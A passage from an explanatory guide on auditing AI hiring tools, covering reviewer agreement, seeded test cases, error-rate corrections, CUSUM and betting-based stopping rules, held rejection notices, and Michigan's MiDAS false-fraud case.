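The advice still changed who got picked. The professionals favoured women when they decided alone but favoured men when they had advice from a model that favoured men, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

In a 2026 study at Macquarie Business School, the type of AI advice also affected how often HR professionals chose disabled candidates. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) reports that an AI that prompted people to focus on job-relevant skills raised the selection rate compared with a standard AI, nearly doubling it in some cases and sometimes pushing it above the neutral level. The study tested a different kind of advice and a different bias, so it doesn't replicate the Washington result, but it is further evidence that AI advice influences professionals'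 choices.

The experiments differ on how much people defer to a tool, so an employer can't know in advance how much its own reviewers will. It can find out by showing reviewers the score for a random part of the batch and comparing their verdicts with those on the rest. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see a prediction, and people who see a prediction with supporting reasons, and checking whether they defer more for some groups or jobs.

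Hiding the tool's score from reviewers is more dependable than asking them to ignore it. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, gave people AI rankings of applicants and found that those who looked up less information made worse choices. Stressing their responsibility, or explaining how the AI might be wrong, did not change that relationship.

### When two people read the same CV

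Independent reviewers may still disagree. In the study reported in Lerner and Bergman's *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, 76 technical recruiters each judged about 30 engineers' CVs. Two recruiters who read the same CV agreed on whether to interview the person 64% of the time. Since the recruiters said yes to 62% of candidates, they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance.

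Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which subtracts the part due to chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The recruiters' figures give (0.64 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.24. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three annotators judged whether 61 candidates matched a job. All three agreed on only 25, and kappa was 0.17. The CV-software company Kickresume got a kappa of 0.49 from its recruiters, but they sometimes changed their verdicts when it showed them the same CV again without telling them, according to HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes*.

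Most of these people were giving a general opinion. Agreement can rise a lot when readers share detailed rules. *Competence-Level Prediction and Resume & Job Description Matching Using Context-Aware Transformer Models* (Li, Fisher and colleagues, 2020) describes a study at Emory University in which readers sorted CVs into four levels of clinical research job or "not qualified". Two experienced recruiters began without guidelines and reached a kappa of only 0.16. They discussed the results, wrote guidelines and tried again on another 50 CVs, with a third reader who was not an expert. After five rounds, the three readers reached 0.61.

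Most of the revisions to the guidelines were definitions. They specified what counted as a clinical setting, how much experience each kind of degree required, and that student research work counted only above 1,000 hours. An employer can do the same before the first weekly review by having two people read 50 old applications, compare their verdicts and rewrite any guideline they understood differently. Agreement may not improve steadily; at Emory it fell slightly in the third round before rising again.

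Raw agreement is a particularly bad measure when nearly every application was rightly rejected. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 rejected applications and each flags five as wrong rejections, but only one application is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, yet kappa is only about 0.16. The employer should therefore report how many of the first reviewer's flags the second reviewer shared, as well as the overall agreement.

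The second reader should read every application the first reader flagged, mixed with a random selection of the others so that an application's presence in the pile doesn't reveal that the first reader flagged it. Whoever settles a disagreement should record whether one reader overlooked a line or the two understood the standard differently. If they understood it differently, the standard needs rewording, and the new wording should apply from the next batch. The original verdicts should stay on file, because overwriting them would erase the evidence of how often the reviewers disagree.

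### Mixed batches and seeded cases

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in application after application may stop expecting problems and so miss them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In visual-search experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people looking for an object missed it more often when few of the images contained one. Reading a CV against a list of criteria is a different task from searching images, so the size of the effect may differ.

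Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, raises the same concern about legal document review. Reviewers may mistakenly mark relevant documents as irrelevant when almost all the others in the pile are irrelevant. They may also judge borderline documents differently in two piles with very different shares of relevant ones, so Dimm recommends mixing the samples before anyone reads them. He gives reasoning for this but no measurements.

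Suppose the coordinator mixes the usual 60 rejections with 20 applications that the tool sent forward and six seeded cases, three of them suitable. About 3 of the rejections, 12 of the advanced applications and 3 of the seeded cases should go forward, or 18 of 86. A reviewer who would have said yes to one application in 20 now expects to say yes to about one in five. The reviewer also can't assume that the tool rejected any given application. If reviewers grow stricter from one month to the next, they will approve fewer of the advanced applications too, which makes the change easier to tell from a change in the tool.

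If batches are richer in suitable applicants, reviewers may come to expect them and pass weak ones more readily, so the seeded cases should include sound rejections as well as wrong ones. Airport security uses a similar check, inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them.

The coordinator can build seeded cases the way Castleman and colleagues built their CV pairs, by removing a required qualification from a suitable CV. But invented cases may be too easy. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese set of recruitment tests, 12 language models judged whether candidates fitted jobs. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, they scored 84% to 95% on constructed pairs but only 52% to 57% on pairs from real recruitment records. Part of that gap may come from the labels, because the real pairs recorded whether people had been satisfied with a match, not whether an expert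 thought it was good. The results are also for models rather than people, but an employer still shouldn't assume that reviewers will do as well on real cases as on invented ones.

Old applications make more realistic seeds. Three people can read one, agree on the answer and save it for a later batch with the name and dates changed. Applications they first disagreed on are especially useful, because a set of unanimous cases would also be too easy. They should use these only if they settled the disagreement by pointing to something in the file. The coordinator should replace seeds regularly and exclude them from the wrong-rejection rate.

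### Correcting the count for reviewers' mistakes

Even a fairly good reviewer can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 5% of rejections are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the sound ones. In 400 rejected applications, that would give:

| | Wrong rejections | Sound rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 361 | 365 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

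The reviewer flags 35 of 400 rejections, or 8.75%, but 19 of the 35 flags (54%) are mistaken. Sound rejections so outnumber wrong ones that a small error rate in reviewing them produces more flags than the wrong rejections do. Applied to the 1,600 rejections in the running example, the reported rate would give an estimate of 140 wrongly rejected people instead of 80.

If the employer knows how often the reviewer makes each mistake, it can work backwards. Let w be the true wrong-rejection rate, c the share of wrong rejections the reviewer catches and f the share of sound rejections the reviewer flags. The reported rate q is then

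q = cw + f(1 − w), so w = (q − f) / (c − f)

In the example, w = (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 3.75 / 75 = 5%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of c and f. Suppose the reviewer caught 16 of 20 suitable seeds and flagged one of 20 unsuitable ones. The exact 95% interval for f runs from 0.1% to 25%. If f were 0.1%, the corrected rate would be about 11%. If f were above 8.75%, the formula would give a negative number, which the employer would have to treat as zero. The employer therefore couldn't tell from these seeds whether the tool was nearly flawless or wrongly rejected one person in nine.

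With n applications read, m₀ unsuitable seeds and m₁ suitable ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − w)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + w² c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − f)

For four weeks of reading, or 240 rejected applications, it works out as follows.

| Unsuitable seeds | Suitable seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 200 | 6.6 points |
| 200 | 20 | 3.2 points |
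| Error rates known exactly | | 2.4 points |

Adding suitable seeds barely helps, because c applies to only 5% of the pool while f applies to the other 95%. An employer using this correction therefore needs many more unsuitable seeds than suitable ones. Even then, the result is much less certain than it would be if reviewers made no mistakes, in which case the standard error would be 1.4 points.

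It is usually better to remove mistaken flags than to correct for them. A sample of 60 produces about five flags, so a second person can check them all in under an hour. If the second and third readers throw out nearly all the mistaken flags and keep the correct ones, the confirmed rate is 4%, and dividing it by the 80% catch rate gives 5%. The same 20 suitable seeds put the catch rate between 56% and 94%, so the answer lies between 4.2% and 7.1%. This range doesn't allow for chance in the sample itself, but it is far narrower than zero to 11%.

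This shortcut fails if the readers share a misunderstanding, since they would then confirm each other's mistakes. It also depends on realistic seeded cases. Suppose the true rate of wrong rejections is 5%, and reviewers catch 95% of the seeded cases but only 70% of the real ones. The confirmed rate will be 3.5%, and correcting it for the 95% catch rate will raise it only to 3.7%.

Rereading unflagged applications is a slow way to measure what reviewers miss. With the error rates above, only about 1% of unflagged rejections are wrong, so a second person who reads ten a week will find one wrong rejection roughly every nine weeks. The rereading is still worth doing because the applications are real, but the seeds provide a measurement much sooner.

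### Recording why each rejection was wrong

Once the verdicts are final, someone opens the tool's record of each wrongly rejected application and looks for the cause.

| Likely cause | How to confirm it | What may need fixing |
|---|---|---|
| The tool lost or misread part of the file | Compare its extracted text with the original | File conversion |
| A knockout rule was wrong or confusing | Compare the rule with the real requirement | The rule or the question |
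| The tool didn't recognise the wording | Rephrase the line and score the CV again | The keywords or the model |
| The score varies by chance | Score the same file several times | The model or the cut-off |
| A person rejected a well-scored applicant | Check the decision log | The recruiter's practice |
| No cause found | Send the case to the vendor | Unknown |

The person doing this should test the explanation before recording it, because plausible reasons are often false. In Lerner and Bergman's study, recruiters most often said they had rejected candidates for a missing skill, but the best predictor of rejection was that the candidate had never worked at a well-known technology company. Reviewers should be equally suspicious of the reasons a tool gives.

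Recording the cause of each wrong rejection, rather than just "reviewer disagreed", also helps the employer find wrongly rejected applicants outside the sample. If seven of a month's 12 wrong rejections came from CVs whose second page had disappeared, the employer can search the whole rejected pool for other files with a missing page.

### Who reads, and for how long

The employer's own recruiters know the jobs and can start at once, but they may have chosen the tool or set its cut-off, and they see its scores every day. If they review the rejected applications, they should at least review those for vacancies they don't handle. Hiring managers know the work best, but managers' exceptions turned out poorly in Hoffman and colleagues' study, so they are more useful for writing the standard and deciding what counts as relevant experience than for picking people they like.

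Any insider may hesitate to report bad news. In follow-up interviews and workshops held by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Only 13 volunteers took part, but the problem is plausible.

Outsiders have less at stake, and a good guide can make up for some of what they don't know, as the non-expert reader at Emory showed. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) describes hiring eight American recruiters through the freelance site Upwork at $25 to $50 an hour. The researchers gave them a test batch and chose the half who agreed most often with the majority as a high-quality group. For a weekly review, it would be safer to select people by their results on seeded cases, since the majority can share a mistake.

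Recruiters normally read CVs much faster than this work allows. In Lerner and Bergman's study, the median was 31 seconds per CV, or 44 seconds for those the recruiter rejected. Judgements that took more than 45 seconds tended to be more accurate, though the study didn't assign reading times at random. Scoring several criteria and noting the evidence for each might take ten minutes per CV. The batch of 86, plus second readings of 15 CVs, would then take about 17 hours a week, compared with ten hours for the 60 rejections alone. Those 17 hours would cost about $425 to $850 at the Upwork rates. An employer that can spare only ten hours would do better to scale the whole batch down, to about 35 rejections mixed with other applications, than to read 60 rejections with the tool's scores showing.

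Careless reading is easier to detect if the system logs when a reviewer opens each file and saves each verdict. Forty verdicts saved in the last half-hour of Friday, or the same comment pasted under every application, suggest that the reviewer did not consider the applications properly, much like the manager in the ICO's case study who glanced at the "red" candidates. Speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer may need only seconds to reject a nurse who has no registration.

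A long run without any flags also has two possible explanations: the reviewer may be missing the tool's mistakes, or the tool may be making almost none. If 5% of rejections are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of them, a week of 60 readings will produce no correct flags about 9% of the time, and three such weeks in a row are very unlikely. The seeds can help tell these explanations apart, because a reviewer who normally catches 80% of suitable seeds has less than a 1% chance of missing all three in a week. If a reviewer does miss all three, the employer should set aside that week's verdicts and give the batch to someone else.

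## When the findings should stop the tool

Once the reviewers have confirmed a week's wrong rejections, the employer has to decide whether to keep using the tool. In the running example, a normal sample of 60 contains about three wrong rejections, so an employer that stopped the tool whenever it found one would stop it in 19 weeks out of 20. The employer needs one trigger for a single case that reveals a fault that must also affect other applicants, and another for the number of unrelated errors.

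### When one case is enough

Suppose reviewers find three wrong rejections this week, which is a normal number, but one of those applicants scored close to zero because the tool extracted no text from a CV in an unusual file format. The tool will treat every other file in that format the same way, so the employer doesn't need to wait for a second case. If 32 of the week's 1,600 rejected applicants used the format and five of them were suitable, the fault raises the wrong-rejection rate only from 5% to 5.3%, a change too small to detect in a reasonable time from counts based on 60 readings.

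The age limits at iTutorGroup were a fault of this kind. Many news reports described the case as being about artificial intelligence, but Seyfarth points out that the complaint described a fixed rule on dates of birth. Anyone who traced one qualified woman's rejection to that rule would have known it rejected every woman of 55 or over. According to the EEOC (2025), the settlement includes an injunction against requesting applicants' birth dates, which the rule relied on.

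Before stopping anything, someone should confirm the cause by reproducing the failure, for example by saving a different CV in the same format and running it through the tool. If the tool reads the second file properly, the first failure was probably isolated and belongs in the weekly count. If the tool fails again, a search of the records will show who else is affected, and the employer can stop automated rejections only for those cases. A mistaken question about a licence may affect one requisition, while an unreadable format affects a few applicants to every requisition. If nobody can tell how far the fault extends, the employer should stop all automated rejections until somebody can.

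After reading one application, a reviewer may also suspect a general fault, such as the tool undervaluing people who change careers. Paired test applications can check this hypothesis within a day. Until that check is done, the case counts as one scattered error.

### Eight in sixty

For scattered errors, the employer can stop the tool when the weekly count of wrong rejections reaches a set limit. If the normal wrong-rejection rate is 5% and reviewers read 60 applications, chance alone produces eight or more wrong rejections in about 1% of weeks, or roughly once in two years. Stopping at eight detects a rise to 15% in about 70% of weeks but a rise to 10% in only about 25%, so a doubling of the error rate takes four weeks to detect on average.

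At 10%, the tool wrongly rejects 160 people a week, 80 more than usual. The table shows how many extra people the tool wrongly rejects under each limit, up to and including the week the rule triggers.

| Stop at | False alarm every | Chance per week of catching a rise to 10% | Average delay | Extra people wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 weeks | 56% | 1.8 weeks | 142 |
| 7 | 34 weeks | 39% | 2.5 weeks | 203 |
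| 8 | 102 weeks | 25% | 4.0 weeks | 322 |
| 9 | 351 weeks | 14% | 7.1 weeks | 565 |

The best limit depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If a stop delays 800 applications by two days while someone investigates, a false alarm every 34 weeks is worth accepting to spare about 120 people each time the error rate doubles. If a stop means cancelling a graduate intake, the employer may prefer a limit of eight. People may also stop taking alarms seriously after several false ones.

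Delays vary widely around these averages. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's guide, notes that the standard deviation of the time to a signal is about as large as the mean. With a limit of eight, a doubled error rate has a 32% chance of lasting more than four weeks before a signal and a 10% chance of lasting more than eight weeks.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the normal rate of wrong rejections, which the employer can only estimate. After 13 weeks with 39 wrong rejections in 780 readings, the employer knows only that the normal rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.8%. If it is really 6.8%, a limit of eight gives a false alarm in about 5% of weeks instead of 1%. The employer should therefore collect several months of counts before making a limit final, using the same reviewers and second readings that it will use later.

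A limit based on the normal rate detects only when a tool gets worse. A tool that has always rejected half the suitable applicants would never trigger it. The employer also needs an absolute limit, such as the highest wrong-rejection rate consistent with its recall target, and should compare the four-week or quarterly total with that limit.

### Adding up small rises with a CUSUM chart

The weekly limit applies to each week separately, so seven wrong rejections one week, six the next and seven the week after would not trigger it, although three such weeks in a row are very unlikely if the tool is working normally. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines results from successive weeks. Hospitals use these charts to monitor surgeons, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes using them, with limits set in advance, on the output of AI tools that read chest X-rays.

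The chart compares two explanations of the reviewers' findings, here that the wrong-rejection rate is still 5% or that it has risen to 10%. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes that *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* sets out, each case adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the second explanation. A wrong rejection is twice as likely, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A sound rejection is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. For a week with x wrong rejections among 60, the total is

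0.693x − 0.054(60 − x) = 0.747(x − 4.34)

A week with five or more wrong rejections is therefore evidence of a rise, and a week with four or fewer is evidence against one. Rounding 4.34 down to 4 lets the employer work in whole numbers and makes the chart slightly more sensitive to small rises. Each week, the coordinator takes last week's value, adds the number of wrong rejections and subtracts 4. If the result is negative, the chart returns to zero:

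new value = max(0, old value + x − 4)

Here are ten invented weeks in which the true rate doubles at the start of week 7. The chart signals when it reaches 6.

| Week | Wrong rejections in 60 | Change | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | +2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | +3 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | +2 | 7 |

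The chart signals in week 10, although no single week reached eight, because the total returns to zero. Without that reset, the total would have been −6 after the first six weeks and only 1 in week 10. *Severe head injury in children*, a study that charted deaths in intensive care, reset its chart at zero for the same reason, to stop "accumulated credit" from good results hiding a later run of bad ones.

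The employer can choose a limit other than 6. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* recommends setting the limit by simulation. The employer generates many sequences of results at the normal rate, runs the chart on each without a limit, and records the highest value each one reaches. If it wants a 10% chance of a false alarm over the period each sequence covers, it sets the limit at the value that only 10% of the sequences exceed.

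This table gives the average number of weeks to a signal for each rule, assuming that the chart starts at zero.

| True wrong-rejection rate | Eight in one week | CUSUM at 6 | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no fault) | 102 | 155 | 80 |
| 8% | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 15% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The CUSUM chart is better at detecting small rises and gives fewer false alarms, while the weekly limit is slightly quicker for large rises, so using both is sensible. Even then, a small fault can do more harm than a large one because it goes undetected for longer. About 290 extra people would lose their chance before a signal after a rise to 8%, compared with about 225 after a rise to 15%.

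An employer that reads applications every day can update the chart after each application instead of weekly. Crowder, in *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM*, calls this version the quickest control chart for detecting small increases in the share of defective items.

### Looking at the data every week

An ordinary significance test of whether the running total is too high to be due to chance has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the employer fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that checking the result before reaching that sample size invalidates the test. An employer that runs the usual two-sided test on its running total every week has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks, and that chance grows with each further week.

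Retesting after every case makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied monitoring systems in which one language model scores another's output. A common test, rerun on a rolling window of recent results after each observation, gave a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

The limit on a CUSUM chart allows for repeated looks, but the chart will still give a false alarm eventually. "Anytime-valid" tests instead limit the chance of ever giving one, however often someone checks. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build theirs as a series of bets. Imagine starting with £1 and betting against the claim that the wrong-rejection rate is at most 5%. After each reading, the money is multiplied by

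1 + λ(z − 0.05)

where z is 1 for a wrong rejection and 0 for a sound one, and λ sets the size of the bet. The bettor may base λ on earlier readings but not on the one about to come. If λ is 1.05, a wrong rejection doubles the money and a sound one costs about 5% of it. At a true rate of 5% the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. In general, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets out, an alarm at 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm below α over an unlimited period.

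The guarantee can delay the alarm. In the ten invented weeks, the first six are normal and shrink the £1 to about a quarter of a penny. The next four multiply it by 67, but that brings it to only 16p. A bet that started in week 7 would have reached £67 and given the alarm in week 10. Timans and colleagues describe the same problem, in which faults that begin late take longer to detect because the test has to overcome the earlier evidence that all was well.

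Starting a new bet every week or month solves this but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used both approaches to monitor models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. One test with a fixed start had at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. A rule that started a new bet each month guaranteed only that false alarms would be at least 20 months apart on average. An employer that wants to catch faults whenever they begin will therefore get occasional false alarms, much as with a CUSUM chart.

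Each reading provides little information, so any method needs many readings to detect a fault. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the detection time as ln(1/α) divided by the average information per observation. For a doubling from 5% to 10%, each reading provides about 0.021 units. A test with a 5% limit on false alarms therefore needs roughly 145 readings, or about two and a half weeks at 60 a week, even if it starts at the same moment as the fault. With a 1% limit, it needs about 220.

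In practice the delay can be longer. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a language model harder questions partway through a test and measured how long their monitor took to raise an alarm. The monitor compared the running error rate with a baseline plus a tolerance, using one human-checked answer and 15 machine-checked ones at each step. The true error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. At 60 human readings a week, those 220 steps would take nearly four weeks. With human checks alone the alarm came at about step 530, so machine checking shortened the delay only slightly. These results also allowed a fairly generous 25% chance of a false alarm.

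The guarantees also depend on assumptions that real data may break. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran an anytime-valid monitor on five sets of real forecasting data. It gave at least one alarm in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data, when its 5% limit on false alarms would have allowed about seven. The same code gave at most one false alarm in 60 runs on artificial data that met its assumptions. Some of the alarms on real data may have been responses to real changes, since Han and Qu do not claim that the data were stable. But the complete system also gave alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no change. The scores the system produced did not meet the test's assumptions, although the experiment didn't identify which part of the system was responsible.

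A weekly random sample avoids some of these problems, because the coordinator draws each application independently of the last. But the normal rate may still change with the season and the mix of vacancies. Before relying on any rule, the employer should run it on several months of past counts to see how often it would have stopped the tool. For a team that reads 60 applications a week, a CUSUM chart is easier to explain than a betting test and probably detects a change about as fast. Betting tests are more useful to an employer that wants to check its results after every reading and needs a firm limit on false alarms.

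### Twenty requisitions, twenty charts

An employer that keeps a separate chart for each requisition will get more false alarms. If each of 20 charts has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which is about one week in every five or six. An anytime-valid test doesn't remove the problem. Timans and colleagues stress that its guarantee covers one chart over time, not a set of charts.

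The simplest correction divides the 1% among the charts, giving each a 0.05% false-alarm rate. Even if reviewers could read 60 applications from every requisition, this would raise the limit from 8 to 11 and reduce the chance of catching a rise to 15% in a given week from 70% to 28%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends less drastic corrections for sets of monitors, which control the share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm.

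Merging all the charts into one isn't a good answer either. In Li's experiments, a single overall monitor never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. But 60 readings spread over 20 requisitions give only three per requisition. Two wrong rejections out of three would happen by chance in 0.7% of weeks, and in only 2.8% of weeks if the error rate doubled. At that sample size, the chart for a single requisition can detect only a severe fault.

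English hospitals have run a large system of this kind since 2007. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a team at Imperial College applies CUSUM charts to deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every general hospital trust, and produces alerts each month. If each chart had a 1% false-alarm rate, an average trust would get more than one false alert a month. The team assesses each alert before sending it to the hospital. One early alert helped trigger the investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

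An employer can take the same approach by responding to an alarm on one requisition with a review of more of its rejected applications, instead of stopping the tool immediately. It can reserve the automatic stop for alarms on the count across all requisitions and for confirmed mechanisms.

### Holding the rejection notices

All these rules take effect after the harm has begun, because the applicants in the week that triggers the alarm have already received their rejections. Acceptance sampling instead checks the week's rejections as a batch before the employer sends them. The employer holds all 1,600 notices until reviewers have read the sample of 60. If seven or fewer of those 60 rejections are wrong, it sends the notices. Otherwise, it continues to hold them while it investigates.

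Holding the rejection notices protects applicants in the week that triggers the stop. If the wrong-rejection rate jumps to 15%, it takes 1.4 weeks on average to reach the limit of eight, and by then the tool has wrongly rejected about 230 extra people. If the notices are held, only about 70 of them will have received a rejection. If the rate rises to 10%, holding the notices reduces the number who receive one from about 320 to 240. This reduction is smaller because most of the wrong rejections happen in weeks that pass the test.

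Holding the notices makes applicants wait longer for an answer. If the tool rejects people from Monday to Friday and reviewers read the sample on the following Monday and Tuesday, the notices can go out on Wednesday, which adds about seven days to the average wait. This delay affects 83,200 people over a year. If the rate jumps to 15% once in that year, holding the notices spares about 160 of them, so around 520 people wait an extra week for each person it helps. Some of those who wait may be putting off a decision about another job.

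An employer can keep much of the benefit while delaying far fewer people by holding notices only after a change to the tool. With four updates a year and a two-week hold after each, 12,800 people would wait instead of 83,200, and the holds would still cover the riskiest weeks. To catch unannounced updates, the employer should also start a hold when the scores of the fixed test applications change.

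Holding the rejection notices helps applicants only if the interview places also stay open, because otherwise someone else may take the last place. A batch that passes the test still contains mistakes. A normal week's 1,600 rejections include about 80 wrong ones, and three out of four batches with twice that many mistakes will pass.

### Graded responses, fixed in advance

An employer can read more applications or investigate as a middle step between doing nothing and stopping the tool. *Severe head injury in children* drew two limits on the same kind of chart, a lower one for a 5% error rate and a higher one for 1%. A weekly review could also use two limits.

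| Finding | Response | How often a sound tool would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 wrong rejections in a week | Read another 60 from the same week | Every 15 weeks |
| CUSUM chart reaches 4 | Investigate, and hold notices meanwhile | Every 43 weeks |
| 8 or more in a week, 12 or more in the combined 120, or CUSUM chart at 6 | Stop automated rejections | About once a year |
| One case with a confirmed shared cause | Stop for everyone it affects | Only by misdiagnosis |

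The extra sample is worth reading. If the employer stops the tool at eight errors in the first 60 readings or at 12 in the combined 120, it catches a doubled error rate in 45% of weeks instead of 25%, while false stops rise only from 1.0% to 1.7% of weeks. Lowering the first limit to seven instead of taking the extra sample would catch the doubled rate in 39% of weeks and cause false stops in 3.0%. The coordinator should keep the extra readings out of the CUSUM chart, since its limits are set for 60 readings a week.

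An investigation should first check whether the reviewers have changed. Li addressed the same problem by having the scoring model rescore a fixed set of cases with human answers at regular intervals. A change in the monitored product couldn't affect those cases, so any shift in their scores had to come from the scorer. When Li replaced the scoring model with another version, the method identified the scorer as the source of the shift in all 60 runs. Seeded cases can serve the same purpose in a weekly review, although six a week will reveal only a large change. If reviewers have started failing seeded cases that are sound, a second team should reread the batch.

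Wrong rejections may also rise because the applicants have changed. If twice as many suitable people apply and the tool misses the same share of them, the number of wrong rejections doubles without any fault in the tool. Xu's monitors separate two similar possibilities. When early repayments rise overall, the team adjusts the predicted level. When a given difference in score corresponds to a difference in early repayment below the preset limit, the team reviews how the scores relate to repayment. An employer can check its interview results, because a stronger group of applicants should also raise the share of interviewed applicants found suitable. The extra people are still wrongly rejected, but the remedy may be to lower the cut-off and interview more people rather than repair the tool.

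An alarm should never change the tool automatically. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the software adapt faster, and repeated alarms turned a brief disturbance into a much larger one. In the case they traced most closely, the peak error was 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. Stopping automated rejections is safer than automatically retraining the tool or changing its cut-off, because the applications wait for a person.

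The employer has to write down the limits, the sample size and the normal error rate before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who learns of eight wrong rejections in the busiest week of the year will easily find reasons to raise the limit to nine, and at nine the rule takes seven weeks on average to detect a doubled error rate. Xu registered the tolerance, the periods and the hypotheses before downloading the loan data. Han and Qu set their standard for success before running their tests, and had to report that their system failed it with all three forecasting models.

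*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that monitoring teams who must specify their tests in advance have to choose between detecting a few kinds of fault well and many kinds poorly, and can't adapt as they learn. Betting tests loosen this constraint because the bettor may change the next bet after every result. An employer can likewise change next month's limits or sample because of what it learned this month, as long as it records the reason and judges this month's results by the limits already in force.

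## Who can stop automated rejections, and what a stop involves

When the findings reach the stopping limit, somebody has to switch off automated rejections. That person needs to hear about the fault, have the power to act on it and be willing to do so. A fraud-detection system in Michigan shows how long a serious fault can last when these conditions aren't all met.

### Michigan's fraud findings

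Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes it as a set of fixed rules. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from people who said they hadn't meant to mislead. MiDAS then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state could seize tax refunds and wages.

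Some of the rules were wrong. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency averaged that sum over all 13 weeks of the quarter, got $723.62 a week, and concluded that he had been working while he claimed benefits.

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that a first review covered 22,427 of the fraud findings and overturned 20,965, or 93%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that by the end of the full review in August 2017, the agency had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. Staff involvement was a limited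 safeguard because staff could apply the same rules as the computer. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the 85% is a rate of false fraud accusations, not of mistaken overpayments.

According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, about 96 weeks. Over that time it made roughly 350 false findings a week. A careful check of ten random findings from an average week would have turned up eight or nine false ones, enough to detect the fault without sophisticated statistics.

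The agency had also received warnings. Before the launch, its consultant CSG suggested that the software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", though the record doesn't make clear which director he told. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette describes a jump in appeals, many of them successful. In one month of 2014, people called the agency more than 260,000 times during business hours, and about 90% of the calls went unanswered.

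A second opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes what individual officials knew and could do. The head of the overpayment collection unit dealt with claimants by phone but had no power to stop collection. When callers questioned a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, received updates every week or two and could order changes, but she testified that she knew of no "issues" with the system. She had the automatic findings turned off around August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. She received the US Department of Labor's written warning in September, after the automatic findings had stopped.

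The agency also had a financial reason to carry on. Charette reports that the fraud findings and fines raised its funds from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year.

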